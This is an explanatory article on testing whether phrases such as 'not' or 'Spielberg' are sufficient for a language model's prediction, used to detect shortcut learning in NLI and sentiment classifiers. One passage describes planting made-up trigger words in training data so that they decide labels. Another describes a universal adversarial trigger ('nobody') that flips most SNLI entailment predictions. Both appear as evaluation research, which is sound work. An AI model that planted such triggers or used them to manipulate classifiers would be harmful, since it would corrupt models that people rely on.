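# Sufficiency of input phrases as a test of shortcut reliance in language models

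## What it means for a phrase to be sufficient

A phrase is sufficient for a language model's prediction if the model keeps that prediction when the rest of the input, called the context, is removed or changed. The phrase may be one word or several, not necessarily adjacent. Most measures of sufficiency come from research on explaining model predictions. For example, if a tool identifies three words of a film review as the reason a classifier rated it positive, the classifier should give the same rating to those three words alone.

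Measuring whether a phrase is sufficient can also expose a shortcut, which is a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in general. A model that relies on a shortcut does well only while that pattern holds. If a phrase alone is enough for the model to predict a label that the phrase should not determine, the model has probably learned the pattern instead of the task.

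### "Spielberg" and "not"

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a logistic regression classifier, which gives each word a single weight, on labelled sentences from film reviews. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" received large positive weights, but so did "Spielberg". Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, so his name predicts praise without expressing any. Similarly, the action star Steven Seagal's name had a larger negative weight than "failure". If Spielberg made a bad film, the classifier might well rate its reviews as positive. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports the Spielberg example along with a more harmful one. A text classifier associated "Spielberg" with genuinely positive words, and "gay" and "black" with offensive ones.

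The word "not" plays a similar role in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Much of the research uses two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). SNLI takes its premises from photo captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 examples from ten genres of written and spoken English. For both datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label.

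Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' habits had left patterns in the hypotheses they wrote. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate something. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, a worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" therefore became strong signs of contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of the MNLI test set drawn from the training genres, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. No one can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without reading the premise, so the extra accuracy must come from clues in the hypothesis's wording.

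Counterexamples to the "not" pattern are rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts only 1,521 examples that combine a negation word with the label "entailment" among the 206,175 training examples in one widely used version of MNLI.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

A test set is normally a random sample from the same source as the training set, so the shortcut predicts the label there too. Using it doesn't lower test accuracy and may raise it. Wang and Culotta therefore separate test sentences where the shortcut helps, such as praise that mentions Spielberg, from those where it misleads, such as complaints that mention him. The second group is small, so errors in it barely change average accuracy. For this reason, researchers now often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut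 feature the model handles worst.

Gururangan and colleagues similarly divided NLI test examples into "easy" ones, which their classifier could label correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it could not. The best of three full NLI models scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The drop suggests that the model relies on shortcuts, though hard examples may be hard for other reasons.

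*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set designed to make word-overlap shortcuts fail. A model might predict that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, any unbroken run of its words, or any complete grammatical unit inside it. HANS has 10,000 examples for each of these rules, generated from templates, and half of them break the rule. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". MNLI contains few examples that would teach a model this, since 2,158 fit the general overlap rule and only 261 go against it. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then a leading language model, did well on the ordinary test set but mostly scored under 10% on the HANS cases that break the rules, where chance is 50%. Later models improved. *Shortcut Learning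 of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base on HANS by around 20%.

Building a test set like HANS takes a lot of labour, because someone must first suspect the shortcut and then write thousands of labelled examples to test for it. In its simplest form, a sufficiency score needs only the model and some inputs it already handles.

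### Sufficient, necessary or merely correlated

Sufficiency and necessity, as used here, describe a model's behaviour, whereas a correlation is a property of a dataset. Anyone can count how often "not" occurs with contradiction without training a model, and the predictions of a model trained on that data might still not depend on the word. Necessity is the counterpart of sufficiency and measures how much the prediction changes when the phrase is removed or altered and the context stays the same.

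A phrase can be sufficient for a model's prediction without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives an example of each, using texts in which human annotators had marked the words that justified the label. One abusive Wikipedia comment contained two insults, only one of which was marked. The model made the same prediction from that insult alone (a sufficiency of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1), but deleting it made almost no difference (a necessity of 0.001) because the other insult was still there. In a natural language inference (NLI) pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. Removing those two words changed the model's prediction (a necessity of 0.999), but the model did not make the same prediction from them alone (a sufficiency of 0.002), although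 a person would find them enough.

Words like "Spielberg" and "not" also differ in whether they are necessary. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define necessity and sufficiency causally, and for the true label instead of the model's output. By their account, a director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for the sentiment of a review, since a reader can still tell the sentiment when the name is blanked out. But if "not" is blanked out of "The differential will not grow", the reader can't tell how the sentence relates to the premise. So "not" is often necessary for the right label, though rarely sufficient. A model is at fault if it changes its answer when "Spielberg" is replaced with another director, but if it changes its answer when "not" is removed, it is usually just reading correctly. Detecting shortcuts that involve words like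 "not" therefore requires a test of sufficiency instead of necessity.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) present a general framework in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. Under it, a phrase's sufficiency is the probability of the prediction given the phrase, and its necessity is the probability of the phrase given the prediction. They liken the two to the precision and recall of a rule that predicts the model's output from the phrase. Both probabilities are calculated over a set of inputs that the researcher chooses, so they depend on that choice as well as on the phrase and the model.

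### The formulas

The usual definitions come from ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced in *ERASER*. Write p(full) for the probability that the model gives, on the full input, to the class it predicts. Then measure the probability of that same class on two cut-down inputs:

sufficiency gap = p(full) − p(phrase only)

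comprehensiveness = p(full) − p(phrase hidden)

Comprehensiveness measures necessity, so a high value means that the phrase mattered. For sufficiency, a small gap means that the model lost little confidence when everything except the phrase was removed, so the phrase is highly sufficient. The gap can also be negative. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, DeYoung and colleagues report an average gap of −0.154 for the words that LIME, an explanation tool, ranked highest. The model was, on average, more confident when given only those words than when given the whole passage, perhaps partly because it was a weak model. The average covers several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

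DeYoung and colleagues call the gap "sufficiency", a term that has caused a good deal of confusion because papers calculate it differently. Carton and colleagues subtract the gap from 1 so that higher is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates the original definition and then flips its sign. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a difference of log probabilities, which can exceed 1 and so isn't directly comparable with the other figures.

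Some papers also mix up the names. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) swaps the two definitions in its prose, describing sufficiency as the change from removing the top word and comprehensiveness as the change from removing everything around it, though its equations follow ERASER. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) defines the basic pair correctly in its appendix but is inconsistent about a "soft" variant, which blanks out part of each word's numerical representation. Under the appendix's formula, high values mean high sufficiency, but the arrow in the results table marks low values as better. Both papers also score the correct label, whereas ERASER scores the predicted one. This difference matters when testing for shortcuts because the revealing examples are often the ones the model gets wrong. It is therefore safer to rely on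 a paper's formula than on the name it gives the metric.

### A worked example and the normalised score

Suppose an NLI model labels a pair of sentences a contradiction and the hypothesis contains "not". The numbers here are invented.

| What the model receives | Probability of "contradiction" |
|---|---|
| The full input | 0.92 |
| "not" alone | 0.80 |
| Everything except "not" | 0.30 |
| Nothing: every word masked | 0.35 |

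The sufficiency gap is 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12, so "not" is nearly enough for the prediction on this input. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.30 = 0.62, so the prediction also depends heavily on "not".

The last row of the table guards against a trap. Some models favour one class by default, and then any scrap of text looks sufficient for it. Carton and colleagues ran into this with a model trained to detect personal attacks on Wikipedia. It leaned so heavily towards "no attack" that a friendly comment in which the annotator had marked nothing at all got a sufficiency of 0.971 for its empty set of words. Their remedy is to measure each phrase against the empty input. First turn the gap round, so that high means sufficient:

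S(r) = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(r))

where r is whatever remains of the input. Then rescale:

normalised sufficiency = (S(phrase) − S(empty)) / (1 − S(empty))

and clip the result to lie between 0 and 1. In the example S(phrase) is 0.88 and S(empty) is 0.43, so the normalised score is 0.45 / 0.57, or about 0.79. As long as the full input gives the highest probability of the three, the formula boils down to something easy to picture. It is the share of the distance from the empty input to the full one that the phrase covers by itself.

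Now suppose the fully masked input already gives 0.75 and nothing else changes. The gap between 0.92 for the full input and 0.80 for "not" alone is still 0.12, but "not" now adds only 0.05 of the 0.17 that the full input adds, so the normalised score falls to 0.05 / 0.17, or about 0.29. Most of the 0.80 comes from the model's default output, not from the word "not".

The correction makes the score more sensitive to small changes in probability when the empty input's probability is close to the full input's, because the denominator is then small. Raising the probability on "not" alone by 0.02 moves the score from 0.79 to 0.82 in the first case, but from 0.29 to 0.41 in the second. If the empty input's probability equals or exceeds the full input's, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

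"Empty" also needs a definition. Carton and colleagues delete the words, while Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, feed in a row of zeros. This choice can change the result. Chrysostomou and Aletras also recommend scoring random words for comparison. Their model trained on Yelp reviews gave random words a normalised sufficiency of 0.23 on other Yelp reviews and 0.41 on short film-review sentences. Without that comparison, 0.41 would have looked respectable, but two established explanation methods did no better than random words on the film-review sentences. For a suspected shortcut such as "not", the same check means scoring other words from the same inputs to see whether "not" scores higher.

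### Hiding the context, changing it, or moving the phrase

The formulas above hide the context, so it cannot counteract the phrase's effect on the model's output. This method takes little compute and gives a number for every input. However, the remaining fragment is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may mean little.

A second test keeps the phrase and puts other real text around it. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) uses a formal version of this test, which draws inputs at random from all those that match the explanation and records the probability that the model gives them the same output as the original. For "not", one would collect many sentence pairs with "not" in the hypothesis and count how many the model calls contradictions. This count has to be compared with the share of pairs that really are contradictions,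 because if that share is 60%, a perfect model will also call 60% of them contradictions. A count above that share would indicate a shortcut, and errors on pairs where "not" appears but the right label is something else would be better evidence.

HANS is a test of this kind, with word overlap as the fixed feature. Joshi and colleagues point out that changing the right answer while keeping the feature fixed requires new words or constructions, and the model may fail because of those rather than because of the feature. The HANS results support this to some degree. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT correctly answered 39% of the cases that depended on a phrase like "the actor and the doctor", but 0% of those that swapped subject and object. Word overlap was complete in both, so it cannot explain the difference by itself.

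The third test inserts the phrase into inputs that lack it and checks whether the predictions switch. In one way this is the most demanding test, because the original context remains and still supports another label. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) reports that placing the word "nobody" in front of SNLI hypotheses made one older model label 99.43% of entailment examples as contradictions. That word came from a search for the most damaging one, so the figure is an extreme, not a typical value. It is also debatable whether the correct label stays the same after "nobody" is added. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) describes a cleaner insertion, which adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MNLI development set. The addition is always true, so the correct label cannot change, and every prediction that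 switches away from it is an error. The odd wording may itself cause some errors, but a companion test that adds "and true is true" offers a rough control.

A phrase can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, "not" might easily be enough to produce a model's prediction when the rest of the input is removed, but not when the context clearly supports entailment. Such a model relies on the word when it has no better evidence, which is a milder fault than ignoring the premise.

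### From a high score to a shortcut

A high sufficiency score is evidence of a shortcut only if the phrase should not determine the label. "The movie is brilliant" is sufficient for a positive rating, and it should be. When a phrase is sufficient but should not be, the model can be expected to fail on inputs that contain the phrase but have a different correct label.

That premise comes from people who understand the task, not from any measurement of the model. Wang and Culotta had two annotators sort words into spurious and genuine ones, and the two agreed about 96% of the time, which suggests that the judgment is mostly easy for film reviews and abusive comments. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that every simple correlation between a feature and a label is spurious in complex language tasks, so the premise would hold for any single word. *Informativeness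 and Invariance* (2022) objects that this view treats all such correlations alike, while a causal account would single out the ones with no direct causal explanation. Joshi and colleagues likewise insist that a model should depend on "not". This disagreement matters less for sufficiency in NLI, since neither side thinks that "not" should decide the label without the premise sentence. It matters more for a word like "brilliant", because the two sides disagree about whether a high score is a fault.

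A low score for "not" is weaker evidence that the model avoids shortcuts than a high score is that it uses one, because the model may rely on some other cue, such as word overlap, which depends on both sentences rather than on any single word.

### Ways to reduce reliance on shortcuts

A debiasing method is a change to the data, the training or the weights meant to make a model rely less on a shortcut. Data balancing drops or reweights training examples until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. With MNLI, dropping examples can discard most of the data. If one sorts the 206,175 examples into six groups by label and by presence of a negation word, then trims every group to the size of the smallest, about 9,100 remain.

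Product of experts first trains a deliberately limited model on the shortcut alone, for instance on hypotheses without premises. As Du and colleagues describe it, the main model then trains with the limited model's probabilities multiplied into its own, so it gains little from learning what the shortcut already predicts. Retraining the last layer keeps the network's internal representation of the text fixed and refits only the final step, from representation to label, on data with equal numbers from each group. Erasing a feature removes the information about whether it is present from the representation, so later steps cannot use it. Erasure suits "Spielberg" better than "not", because a correct answer often depends on "not".

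Each method produces a different model, which complicates any ranking by sufficiency. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that averaged sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can have notably different minimum and maximum possible values between models, even on the same short film-review sentences. A debiased model might therefore have a larger raw gap than the original only because its scores have a different range.

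## Finding sufficient phrases by hiding one word at a time

To calculate a sufficiency score for a word such as "not", a researcher must first suspect that the model relies on it. Without a suspected word, a program can search for candidates by hiding the words of an input one at a time and checking whether the model keeps its prediction. The words left at the end are a sufficient phrase. This search returns a phrase for almost every input, so the harder task is working out which phrases reveal a shortcut.

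### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, define the target of the search precisely. A sufficient input subset is a set of words that keeps the model's confidence at or above a chosen threshold when a mask hides everything else, and that contains no smaller set which does the same. Write f(S) for the probability that the model gives to the class in question when only the words in S are visible, and τ for the threshold. Then S is a sufficient input subset if

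f(S) ≥ τ, and f(S′) < τ for every smaller set S′ inside S.

Testing every set of words is impractical, since a sentence of 20 words has more than a million of them. Carter and colleagues use backward selection instead:

1. Mask each visible word in turn and run the model on each version.
2. Permanently mask the word whose absence leaves the probability highest, and note its place in the order.
3. Repeat until every word is masked.
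4. Restore the words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches τ. The restored words are a sufficient input subset.
5. Mask that subset and search the remaining words for another one. Stop when the remaining words together no longer reach τ.

Suppose a classifier reads "Spielberg made a wonderful film" and the threshold is 0.90. With invented numbers, the first round might go like this:

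| Words still visible | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Spielberg made a wonderful film | 0.98 |
| Spielberg made wonderful film | 0.95 |
| Spielberg wonderful film | 0.88 |
| Spielberg wonderful | 0.96 |
| wonderful | 0.94 |
| (none) | 0.50 |

Restoring "wonderful" alone brings the probability back to 0.94, so "wonderful" is the first subset. The probability had earlier dipped to 0.88 before recovering. A search that stopped at the dip would have returned four words, three of them unnecessary, so Carter and colleagues mask every word before restoring any.

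The next round hides "wonderful" and searches the other four words. If "Spielberg" alone gives 0.91, it becomes a second subset. The search has then exposed the shortcut even though the model rates the review correctly and also has good evidence for its rating. A search that returns only one phrase per input would have missed the shortcut.

Backward selection takes 5,050 runs of the model to find one subset of a 100-word review, although many of these can run in parallel. It also guarantees slightly less than the definition requires. Removing any single word from the subset drops the probability below τ, but removing two at once might not. If the fully masked input already reaches τ, the procedure returns nothing, because the class is then the model's default.

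Carter and colleagues tried the method on beer reviews, with two networks that predict a beer's aroma rating from the text. One was an LSTM, which reads the words in order, and the other was a convolutional network, which responds to short runs of words. The two performed similarly, but "delicious" and "very nice" were sufficient subsets only for the convolutional network, while subsets built around "complex" and "aroma" came mostly from the LSTM. "Delicious" is a shortcut much like "Spielberg". It describes taste rather than aroma, and it predicts the aroma rating presumably because beers that taste good also tend to smell good.

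### When the remaining words make no sense

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that seems to matter least and stops just before the prediction would change. They found that the remaining words are often baffling. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, they shortened the question and left the passage unchanged. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments". It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

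For SNLI, they removed words from the hypothesis and kept the premise. One premise described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis was "Two man is dancing on the street". When only "dancing" was left, the model still predicted contradiction, though that word, if anything, supports entailment. Its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. Such short inputs were common, with reduced SNLI hypotheses averaging 1.5 words and reduced SQuAD questions 2.27.

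Feng and colleagues tested whether people could classify the reduced inputs, using examples that the model had classified correctly. On SNLI pairs labelled entailment, crowd workers' accuracy fell from 76.4% on the full text to 27.7% on the reduced text. On pairs labelled contradiction, it fell only from 76.2% to 60.6%, though the smaller drop may partly reflect what people guess when shown a stray word. Other workers compared each reduced input with one cut at random to the same length, and showed no clear preference.

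Feng and colleagues attribute this mostly to overconfidence. Ordinary training never shows a model an input for which no label is right, so nothing teaches it to become less confident as the search removes words. On this reading, "dancing" is just the word that happened to be left when the search stopped, not evidence that the model learned to associate it with contradiction.

They supported this explanation by training the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, but the average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.27 words to 4.97. One question that had been reduced to "did" was now reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?". The same training with randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect. The fix was partial, since reduced SNLI hypotheses still averaged 2.2 words.

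Some of the nonsense may instead reflect real patterns in the training data, as one of Feng and colleagues' results suggests. When they gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time. Overconfidence peculiar to one network would not produce that much agreement, although two networks could default to the same prediction when the hypothesis is very short.

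Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested the idea on small photographs. They used backward selection to keep 5% of the pixels in each image, then trained new classifiers on those pixels alone. One type of network scored 92.5% on test images reduced in the same way, matching its accuracy when trained and tested on full images. With a random 5% of pixels, it scored only about 50%. Four people who tried to classify images from the selected pixels alone averaged 19.2%.

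So a pattern can look meaningless to people and still predict the label. A weakness of the experiment is that the network that chose the pixels had seen the whole image, so the pixels' positions could reveal its prediction, and the new classifiers may have learned to use those positions. Either way, the words left over from a single input aren't enough to determine whether a model has learned a pattern. We need other inputs that contain the same words.

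### Testing the leftover words on another dataset

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, combine input reduction with a check of this kind. They rank the words of an input by integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from an empty input to the real one and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each word. Then they mask the words from least to most important until the predicted label flips. The words still visible just before the flip, together with the original label, form what they call an inference pattern. For example, if a sentence has shrunk to "don't like" just before its label changes from negative to positive, the pattern is "don't like" → negative.

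The check uses two datasets with labels. One is from the same source as the model's training data (in-distribution), and the other comes from somewhere else (out-of-distribution). Haraguchi and colleagues calculate three numbers for each pattern:

generality = 100 × (out-of-distribution inputs with the phrase that the model gives the pattern's label) / (all out-of-distribution inputs with the phrase)

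in-distribution accuracy = 100 × (in-distribution inputs with the phrase that the model correctly gives the label) / (in-distribution inputs with the phrase that the model gives the label)

F1 difference = F1 on out-of-distribution inputs with the phrase − F1 on the whole out-of-distribution dataset

F1 measures performance by balancing missed cases against false alarms. A pattern counts as a shortcut if its generality is above 50, its in-distribution accuracy is above 70 and its F1 difference is below −0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a drop of more than 5 points on the 100-point scale used below. These thresholds mean that the model usually gives the label when the phrase is present, that this works well on familiar data, and that the model does worse than usual on unfamiliar data containing the phrase.

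The reduction only produces candidate phrases. The generality score is then used to choose between them, by keeping each phrase and changing its context in complete sentences written by people. This avoids judging the phrases on masked inputs, which can give misleading results.

Haraguchi and colleagues tested two versions of RoBERTa. One was trained for NLI on MNLI, and they checked its patterns on ANLI, a dataset designed to be hard for models. The other was trained for sentiment classification on tweets from TweetEval, and they checked its patterns on Amazon reviews. Both tasks have three labels. They ran the reduction on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs and dropped any pattern whose phrase appeared in fewer than 100 out-of-distribution examples. These are the patterns they chose to report, with the F1 difference in points. All the NLI phrases are in the hypothesis.

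| Pattern | Generality | In-distribution accuracy | F1 difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "never" → contradiction | 80.3 | 99.3 | −9.0 |
| "soon" → neutral | 64.1 | 100.0 | −6.5 |
| "is", "always" → neutral | 60.8 | 96.6 | −5.2 |
| "not" → contradiction | 55.0 | 94.5 | −55.6 |
| "worst" → negative | 97.5 | 81.7 | −25.4 |
| "Excellent" → positive | 96.2 | 100.0 | −7.2 |
| "Perfect" → positive | 96.0 | 88.6 | −12.9 |
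| "poor" → negative | 87.1 | 76.0 | −12.9 |

The method recovered the negation words that Gururangan and colleagues had found by studying the dataset, without needing a list of candidate words. Most of the phrases it flagged in NLI were in the hypothesis, which fits the earlier finding that models can often guess the label without the premise. It also found new associations between the neutral label and the phrases "soon" and "is always".

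Generality means little without knowing what share of the pairs deserve the label, as "never" and "not" show. The model predicted contradiction for 80.3% of the ANLI pairs containing "never", but its F1 on those pairs was only 9 points below its overall score of 77.8. Many of those pairs may really have been contradictions. For pairs containing "not", it predicted contradiction just 55% of the time, yet its F1 fell to about 22.

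The F1 difference is also limited because it counts every error on inputs with the phrase, including those where the model predicts a label other than the pattern's. If the model did badly on pairs with "soon" because statements about the future are difficult, the F1 difference would still suggest that it relied on the pattern "soon" → neutral. ANLI's design also favours examples that models get wrong, so the drop of 55.6 points for "not" may partly reflect the choice of dataset and might have been smaller on a less adversarial one.

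The evidence for the new patterns is therefore the weakest. "Is always" passed the F1 threshold by only 0.2 points, and it appears in only 102 of the MNLI examples. "Soon" passed by a somewhat larger margin, but neither result has an error bar. Both could plausibly be habits of the crowd workers, since adding that something will happen "soon" is an easy way to write a hypothesis that the premise neither confirms nor contradicts.

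### Why "Excellent" counts as a shortcut

It may seem odd to list "Excellent" alongside "not", since Wang and Culotta's annotators would surely have sorted it with the genuine words.

Haraguchi and colleagues use measurement instead of that human judgment. They define a shortcut as any pattern that works on familiar data and does worse on unfamiliar data, whatever the words mean. They suggest that sentiment words might fit this definition because Amazon reviews with a neutral label often mix praise and complaint, as in "I hate the wrapping, but it works pretty well." The model seems to pick up one sentiment and ignore the other. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, such a word is necessary but not sufficient, like "not" in NLI.

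The argument is partly reasonable, because a model that relies on "Excellent" and ignores the complaint in the next clause is making a mistake that a developer would want to know about. But the drop in F1 has other possible causes. Tweets and product reviews are different kinds of text, and the two datasets may define "neutral" differently. If so, the model could interpret a review correctly and still be marked wrong. There is also contrary evidence from tests that reword the text, as *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found no sentiment words that its model used as shortcuts in film reviews.

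A definition based on performance also makes the verdict depend on the second dataset. For the same model, predicting positive from "excellent" could count as a shortcut on Amazon reviews and as sound reasoning on a dataset with few mixed reviews. The result on Amazon reviews is useful to someone about to use a tweet classifier on them, but a verdict that changes with the dataset is less satisfactory to someone who wants to know what the model has learned. The evidence against "never" is stronger because we also have an independent reason to think the word should not decide the label.

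### What the search can miss

The method handles only patterns made of particular words, so it cannot find the word-overlap shortcuts that HANS tests for. It also needs two labelled datasets for the same task, which may not exist for some tasks or for languages with few resources.

Sometimes the label stays the same even when almost every word is masked. Haraguchi and colleagues then record the last visible word, but acknowledge that this pattern may not be genuine. The model may predict that label by default, in which case Carter and colleagues' procedure returns no subset.

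Stopping at the first flip can also leave words that the model doesn't need, because a prediction can fail at one step and recover at the next, as the dip in the Spielberg example shows. The extra words make a phrase less likely to appear in 100 out-of-distribution examples, and the filter discards phrases that don't. The method also has no confidence threshold. With three labels, a label can stay on top with a probability barely over a third, which is much weaker sufficiency than a τ of 0.90 requires.

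Finally, Haraguchi and colleagues' version works only for models that have a mask token, a special symbol that stands in for a hidden word, and many large language models do not have one. A search can avoid this limit by deleting text instead. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) did so in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* with six language models of 8 to 72 billion parameters. Their prompt contained a worked example showing how to turn a programming request into a logical formula. The search tried deleting smaller and smaller chunks of the example, and kept a deletion only if the model still produced the same formulas for two test requests.

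On average, the search removed 65.3% of the example's characters. The models mostly needed the labels and logical expressions, and could do without much of the prose. This measures which parts of a prompt format are sufficient and doesn't test for shortcuts, and two requests are limited evidence that the rest of the text is redundant. Still, the result shows that the search can run on a current language model using only its outputs.

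### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Haraguchi and colleagues had no ground truth for checking their patterns. They could compare them with shortcuts that other researchers had reported, but they could not verify new patterns, such as "soon", or count the shortcuts their method had missed.

One response is to create data for which the correct explanation is known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted a shortcut in the training data and tested whether an explanation method could find it. They took two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments, copied some of the examples, inserted made-up words into the copies and set the labels to match those words. Adding the copies made each dataset 20% larger. In the simplest version, one made-up word meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In a harder version, such a word determined the label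 only if a particular second word was also present. In another, both words were present and their order determined the label.

Two checks test whether the model uses the planted words. On test examples that all contain the shortcut, a model trained on the altered data should be right almost every time, and the lowest accuracy across all datasets and models was 99.7%. A model trained on the original data should do no better than chance on the same examples, and it scored 50%. Nothing else in those examples predicts the label, so the first model must be using the planted words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, calls the protocol important because words that people mark as evidence show what ought to matter but cannot show what the model used.

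Bastings and colleagues then used each method to rank the words of an input by importance, and measured how many of the planted words came out on top. No method was reliable in every setting. The results are a problem for Haraguchi and colleagues, who rely on integrated gradients for their ranking. For BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, the best version of integrated gradients put a single planted word first in 99% of the long film reviews, but in only 71% of the short ones and 69% of the comments. A cruder method, which uses only the size of the gradient at the input itself, found at least 99% of the planted words in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. For LSTMs, the cruder method did much worse, and integrated gradients was usually better.

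A bad ranking probably causes more missed shortcuts than false ones. If integrated gradients gives "never" a low score, the search masks it early. If the label flips at that point, the pattern will contain "never" along with many other words, and the filter for rare phrases will probably remove the pattern. If the label doesn't flip because other words also support the label, "never" drops out of the pattern. Carter and colleagues saw a related problem in their beer reviews. When they used integrated gradients to order the words, subsets as short as those found by their own method, backward selection, often failed to reach the threshold, and subsets that did reach it were much longer. Backward selection avoids this by rerunning the model after every removal, which takes much more computation.

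Planted shortcuts are easier to find than natural ones. A made-up word has no meaning apart from its rule, and within that rule it always determines the label, whereas "not" changes what a sentence says and appears with all three labels. A method that misses planted words is unlikely to do well on real ones, but a method that finds planted words may still miss "not". Bastings and colleagues also tested rankings rather than complete searches, so it is not yet known how many planted shortcuts Haraguchi and colleagues' full procedure would recover.

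Planting shortcuts can also test whether a measure gets the amount of reliance right. *HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) planted shortcuts in the hulls of ships in photographs. Classifiers whose predictions changed more often when the hull was swapped had lower worst-group accuracy (a correlation of −0.94 across 45 combinations of shortcut, training method and random seed). However, this measure is closer to necessity than to sufficiency. On ordinary ship photographs, a classifier that was quite sensitive to hull swaps gave a ship the type of its new hull only 4.8% of the time when the rest of the ship indicated another type.

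## What to put in place of the hidden words

A sufficiency score compares the model's output on the full input with its output on an altered one, so something has to replace the hidden words. In the earlier worked example, masking everything except "not" left the probability of contradiction at 0.80. The model may treat "not" as strong evidence of contradiction, or a row of mask tokens with one word in it may push this network towards contradiction, whatever the word is. Normalising against the fully masked input removes only the part of the second effect that also appears when every word is masked.

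### Missing words or strange inputs

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) try to state exactly what is wrong with inputs in which words have been replaced. They argue that a trained model is a fixed function, so if its confidence falls when a mask token replaces a word, the replacement caused the fall. Asking what the model would have done if masked inputs had been familiar is asking about a different model. They therefore find too weak the usual objection that nobody can tell whether a model does worse because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar.

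Hase and colleagues object that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but a score from masking may not. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains its predictions by masking. Every explanation compares the model's output for a word with its output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The second output depends instead on the pretrained network, the training settings and the random seed, and a developer could even set it on purpose. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey something other than what their readers assume.

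This matters especially for shortcuts, because a model learns them from its training data. If training the same model with another random seed would change the 0.80 for "not" to 0.50, the 0.80 is poor evidence of what the model learned from that data.

### Five replacements compared

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of hiding words.

| Replacement | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | The original sequence, with the network's attention to the hidden words switched off |
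| Mask token | A special token in place of each hidden word |
| Deletion | A shorter text containing only the remaining words |
| Zero vector | A row of zeros in place of each hidden word's numerical representation |
| Infilling | Plausible words from another language model, with the prediction averaged over several fillings |

They had no direct way to measure how strange an input is to a model, so they used accuracy as a stand-in. They trained ten versions each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Then they hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words with each replacement method and measured how far accuracy fell. Every method hid the same amount of text, so they attribute any difference in accuracy to the replacement.

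The attention mask and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 points with BERT on SNLI, and by up to 5.48 points with RoBERTa. Zero vectors did up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens with BERT on SST-2. Deletion and zeros, the two versions of an "empty" input used by Carton and colleagues and by Chrysostomou and Aletras, both ranked below the top two.

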